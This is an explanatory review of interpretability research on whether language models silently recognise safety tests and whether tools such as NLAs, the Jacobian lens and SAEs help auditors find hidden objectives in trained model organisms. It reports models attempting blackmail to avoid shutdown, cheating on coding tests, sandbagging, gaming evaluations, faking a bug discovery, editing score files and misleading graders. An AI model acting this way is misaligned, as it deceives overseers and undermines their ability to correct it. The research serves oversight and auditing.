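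Even a few false alarms could inflate such a count. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate on Claude.ai suggests that false alarms are much rarer than that in ordinary conversations. The rate was also low for real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful, which look more like safety tests.

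On benchmarks, however, the grader counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A model may recognise a familiar type of problem without drawing any conclusion about its situation. The 26% is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 often recognised the benchmark, but weaker evidence that it believed someone was testing it.

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. Steering the model towards "test" raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. They also rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise. These checks support the measure,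 but rewriting a prompt would also lower the rate if the NLA were detecting only benchmark formatting.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar results with a different readout, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). It scores activations by how strongly the lens promotes "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. At the start of Claude's turns in audit transcripts, this score separated positions that the NLA method had flagged from others with an AUROC of 0.853. The agreement makes it less likely that the suspicion is an artifact of the NLA method, but both methods could be responding to text that looks artificial.

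The NLA rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage, and even descriptions of tokens next to the model's remark often contained no sign of awareness.

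### Removing "fake" from the blackmail scenario

In the blackmail scenario, Claude is an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers chose 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation", "mock" and "testing", and removed their J-lens directions at every token position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

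| | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Claude said it was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The fall from 71% to 3% is less informative than it looks. A J-lens direction is defined as one that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, so removing the directions for "scenario" and "testing" should make Claude talk less about tests whether or not it has recognised that it is being tested.

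The 13 blackmail attempts are better evidence, since the method doesn't guarantee them. In the published examples, Claude also reasoned about the shutdown as if it were real. But removing the directions might have caused blackmail only by stopping Claude from writing "this is clearly a test", since that sentence could itself have steered the rest of its reasoning.

The normal runs offer some evidence against this. In about 52 of them, Claude did not mention a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of those. If it had attempted blackmail at the 7% rate seen in the altered runs, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been only 2%. This calculation is rough because the runs came from just six prompts, and those 52 or so may have come from less tempting ones.

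The removed words might also describe the story rather than Claude's own situation. "Fake" appeared in the J-lens when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug, and it presumably referred to the bug. In the blackmail scenario, Claude could represent the emails as badly written fiction without concluding that someone was assessing it. The difference may not matter much for predicting behaviour, since a model that believes its victims are fictional could also act differently with real ones.

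The ablation may also have done other damage. The altered model was compared with an unaltered one, and a better control would remove 28 equally prominent words unrelated to tests. The random features in the Sonnet 4.5 system card partly fill this gap, since they caused no misaligned actions in the same model, though in different scenarios. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused to blackmail anyone, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

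*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms to act differently in evaluations, which gives researchers something closer to a ground truth. If a model writes one kind of code in tests and another kind elsewhere, its code shows which situation it has recognised, and researchers can compare this with a readout of its internals. But such a model may represent tests more clearly than an ordinary one does, so a method that works on it could still fail on others.

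### Findings from newer models

Models from more than one company show evaluation awareness. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost none to close to American levels within a few months.

Anthropic measured unspoken awareness again in Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that the internal readouts suggested awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the readouts, 0.8% only in the model's words and 0.3% in both. The readouts therefore clearly showed awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model mentioned it. If they miss unspoken awareness as often, the true share of turns with unspoken awareness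 is considerably higher than 6.5%.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter definition. An investigating model with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this score:

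| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because that figure came from a different measure. As cheema also objects, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge can connect a readout to a choice the model would have made anyway.

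*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured behaviour directly. It put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat on a task, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment and one wording. It also tests what Fable 5.2 does when told that it is being tested, so how often the model cheats when it works this out silently remains unknown.

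## Do these methods help auditors find hidden behaviour?

It is hard to tell whether a readout of a production model's activations is right, because nobody can look up the model's unstated beliefs or goals. Researchers get round this by training models, called model organisms, to have a particular hidden behaviour. In an auditing game, people or AI agents investigate one of these models and try to identify the behaviour without being told what it is. The researchers already know the behaviour, so they can measure how much a tool helps the auditors find it.

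### A model that pleases its graders

The best-studied model organism comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings, and a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These include rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate and rating responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor has to work out that dozens of odd habits all come from one objective, which is to produce responses that reward models supposedly rate highly.

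*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success at this auditing game depended heavily on access to the model's training data, so interpretability explains only part of the teams' success.

A follow-up by Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford study. The second SAE seems to have omitted the relevant concepts because they were rare in its training text. The model had learned about reward-model biases in both cases, and only the SAE's training text differed.

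The result also makes the successful SAE less impressive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may have been a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating documents. An auditor with the data can search it directly. In a real case, the relevant documents might be very rare, or no particular document might be responsible.

### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made the game harder. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE for the same model only on generic text. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the audited model knew its habits exploited documented reward-model biases.

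According to Anthropic's announcement, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and ran the NLA over the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the habit as a known reward-model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

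The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents cited no feature in their reports for the reward-model bias that explained those habits.

A 13% win rate may be more useful than it sounds when an audit can be repeated. If the runs are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time, compared with 26% at a 3% win rate. But the auditor would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

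The NLA's advantage may come from its verbalizer's weights rather than from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so it already held what the organism had learned from the Oxford documents. It could use that knowledge to mention reward-model bias even if the activation contained only a hint of it. This hardly matters to an auditor, since a company could copy its own model in the same way, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence that the model's activations represented reward models when it added the chocolate.

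The researchers also had earlier work to guide their choice of layer. They read one just before the model's midpoint, where that work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The NLA still raised the win rate when agents could search all of the training data. It gave no benefit when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the Oxford documents, because the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The agents did worse with the full data. They seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there.

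### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Tests on one model organism can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B by training each of 14 behaviours into the model in four ways. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with ordinary ones, and half from 40,000 documents describing the behaviour.

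Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained half of the models only on examples of evasive answers and the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. The models trained with KTO confessed less often.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had 25,000 tokens to investigate and then made ten guesses; one correct guess was enough for success. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

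| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of raw text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

*Average success over the 56 models, from Sheshadri and colleagues.*

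None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. In raw text completion, the model continues a passage without a chat format, which may expose things it has learned to hide as an assistant. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Raw text completion was ahead partly because of how the researchers made the models. It succeeded over 80% of the time on models trained with documents, presumably because those models could continue such a document, but it was much less effective on models trained on conversations.

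On average, five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and on examples of evasive answers. They made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the same training against confession. On the KTO models, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. Activation oracles were among the better tools, while SAE features and the logit lens helped little on any group.

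This is a fairly weak test of SAE features, though. The agent received features from 50 fixed prompts, such as "What is your goal?", and could not apply the SAE to its own conversations. A filter had already removed features that looked syntactic or incoherent. The features came from a public dictionary for the original Llama model, and the tool kept only the 50 most active at each token. That limit would have excluded both the Lakers and California features on the earlier prompt about Kobe Bryant.

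Fixed prompts are especially likely to miss behaviour that depends on the situation. In one test, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the activation-based tools helped to find this behaviour. Another tool had the model write user messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, agents found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

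SAE features did help in some cases. With ordinary chat, the agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features, it found the scepticism in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about specific policies. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the batch tools.

### When the auditor has the evidence and misses the answer

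Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can return good evidence without improving the agent's success rate, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One of several reasons they give is that agents sometimes ignore a tool altogether. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could use raw text completion without a helper, they never did.

Tools can also distract the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. Agents that read another auditor's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. The summaries mostly covered dramatic scenarios such as sabotage, so the agents missed some behaviours they would otherwise have found.

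The most relevant example for feature dashboards is a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The auditing agent saw a relevant active feature with a reasonable label, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating on tests. A perfect dictionary with perfect labels would not have been enough, because the agent also needed to guess why a feature for input and output formats might be active.

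The agents had the same trouble with summaries in plain English. The summaries described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was its hidden behaviour, but agents mistook this for flattery. Some of this trouble may be due to Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

The benchmark probably also understates the value of looking inside a model, since auditors can spot a model that flatters everyone from any conversation with it. Activations should matter more when the behaviour doesn't appear in the auditor's conversations. In a separate game with models that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging), Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that auditors could not identify those models from their outputs alone.

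### Words that appear in misaligned models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to the model that pleases its graders. At the start of each response, the researchers checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 words at each of the middle layers. Both appeared consistently, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

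The comparison with the normal model is good evidence of a real difference. But the researchers already knew to count "reward" and "bias", so it is less clear that an auditor would have noticed. Most of the other words in the readout were ordinary, such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An auditor who saw "reward" and "bias" among them might suspect something, but would still have to guess what the hidden behaviour was.

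MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the second model organism on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding environments. The model cheated on many of the tasks and also became misaligned in ways it hadn't been trained to be. Safety training then fixed its behaviour in chats but not in coding work.

Gurnee and colleagues compared copies from each stage with a normal model on 40 ordinary coding prompts. One prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers and mentioned no tests. The researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the J-lens at that word. It showed "code", "request" and "prompt" in the normal model, but words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" in the other three copies.

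Many of these words appeared after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, so they can't simply be a record of bad behaviour. They may show that the model associates its own coding with cheating because it has read about the subject. Still, reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so it seems to rise and fall with the misalignment to some extent. The signal was weaker over the first 20 tokens of the model's own replies than on the forced "I".

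### Silent dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.6

Nobody deliberately trained Claude Opus 4.6 to be dishonest, but Anthropic's audits before its release caught it in several dishonest acts. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens during four of them:

| What the model did | Words in the J-lens |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in a codebase, so added one and planned to report it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" |
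| Edited a file of performance scores when asked to improve the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one and did not mention it | "hiding", then "secret" |
| Had a second agent approve its action and passed the approval off as a human's | "fake", "fraud", then "unsafe" |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written any word about deception. In the third, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer, so it can't have been a reaction to that answer. Gurnee and colleagues think the word came from the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the word could easily have taken it for a plan to deceive.

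An NLA gave a fuller account of a similar case, in which researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91, active on the original question, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone.

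NLAs also gave a reason to suspect Claude Mythos Preview of deliberate deception. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and set a variable called No_macro_used to "True". The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, a purpose that never appeared in the model's output.

These cases show that the readouts can contain information about misbehaviour nobody planted. But an auditor can't tell from them how often an alarm would be false, because the researchers chose examples in which they already knew the model had misbehaved. Programmers also use "fake" for harmless test data, so an auditor would need to know how often these words appear in honest coding sessions.

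Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that words of this kind affect honesty. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it and asked for them, then tested it without interruptions. The tests used 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and the model had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 (fully admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training.

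The training had also made words such as "honestly" and "truth" more prominent in the J-lens. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 related tokens, the score rose back to 0.22, and the original model scored 0.25 after the same removal. In a second test, which used 100 role-plays with secret instructions to deceive the user, the removal undid only part of the improvement.

### Word lists against sentences

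Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated investigator running on Opus 4.6. The investigator assessed 18 claims about the model's internal reasoning in six transcripts, for example about whether it had planned a rhyme. A judge model scored the investigator's work on each claim out of ten, with up to five points for the answer and up to five for the evidence. Other investigators did the same task with an NLA or an SAE.

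The J-lens did somewhat better than the SAE overall. It did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts but much worse on the other two. In the experiment where the system prompt rewarded even numbers, the J-lens scored 4.5 and the NLA scored 10.0. The J-lens readout included "reward", but the investigator could not establish from single words that the model suspected a test. On the English message that received a Russian reply, the J-lens scored 6.0 and the NLA scored 9.9.

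The answers counted as correct came from the NLA paper, which gives the NLA a large advantage. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The J-lens showed no Russian words that early, so the investigator answered no and lost points. If the NLA had been wrong about this, the investigator would have lost points for a correct answer.

The main results so far come from different tasks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

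| Method | Task | Score | Comparison | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | Find the motive of the model that pleases its graders, without training data | 12–15% | Under 3% without an NLA | Training two copies of the model; about 500 tokens per activation |
| SAE | The same | Under 3% | No reliable gain over chat | Training a dictionary; cheap to run |
| SAE | Find scepticism about AI regulation | 8 of 16 runs | 1 of 16 with chat only | Filtering and reading many labels |
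| Activation oracle | The same | 14 of 16 runs | 1 of 16 with chat only | Training the oracle; five queries per token |
| Batches of text completions | Find any of 14 behaviours | 58.0% | 35.5% with chat only | Up to 100 extra prompts per call |
| J-lens | Judge claims about the even-number reward | 4.5 out of 10 | 10.0 with an NLA | One precomputed matrix per layer |

*Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Anthropic, Sheshadri and colleagues, and Gurnee and colleagues.*

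The reinforcement learning stage for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has an earlier copy of the model can look for what training changed. Such comparisons revealed Claude Sonnet 4.5's features for fake content and the secret Taboo words. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after extra training to work out what the training was about. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this agent did significantly better than agents that could only prompt the model. The AuditBench SAE tool did not compare the altered model with the original Llama model, although the original was available. It ranked features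 by how active they were in the altered model, so a feature that training had strengthened could still fall below the cutoff.

A comparison also reveals changes unrelated to the hidden behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their models with the original, they found that training had made the models go off topic, invent facts such as their own size, and occasionally use sexual language in unrelated replies. The full training of a production model changes thousands of things on purpose, so the unwanted change would be harder to pick out.

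### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Minder's group found that training a model on one narrow subject tends to alter a small, readable part of its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this finding as a reason their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed gradually in ordinary training. If so, methods that read activations probably succeed more often on their models than they would on models with gradually developed faults.

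AuditBench shows that auditors' success depends heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and examples of evasive answers, and 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the harder group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A laboratory that tested its tools only on the easier group would greatly overestimate them.

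Planting a behaviour can also leave accidental traces in a model. In the first version of AuditBench, a mistake in the KTO data taught models to continue past the end of their reply and write the user's next message. The flaw appeared in 20% of the transcripts the researchers checked, almost all of them from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the flaw, an auditor could have used it to identify which models someone had tampered with, or investigated it instead of the planted behaviour.

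Planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, whereas nobody trained Claude Opus 4.6 to hide its tendency to reply in Russian. The people who investigated the Russian replies also had examples to start from and knew which transcripts to read.

The model that learned to cheat on code is a better stand-in for natural misbehaviour than most test models, because its wider misalignment developed during reinforcement learning without being trained directly. But it was also first trained on documents about cheating, and that training alone made many of the suspicious words appear in the J-lens. A stronger test would use a model that learned to cheat without such documents, and auditors who did not know which words to look for.

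### What the laboratories do now

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that one of them, Google DeepMind's, had stopped focusing on ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works on problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures its progress empirically. It had already made basic SAE research a lower priority in March 2025.

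Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully through their components and how those interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

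One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

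An investigator with one suspicious transcript has enough compute to run an NLA and enough time to check the explanations it produces by other means. A monitor has to process every token as the model runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs take too much compute for that, but probes or SAE features might not.
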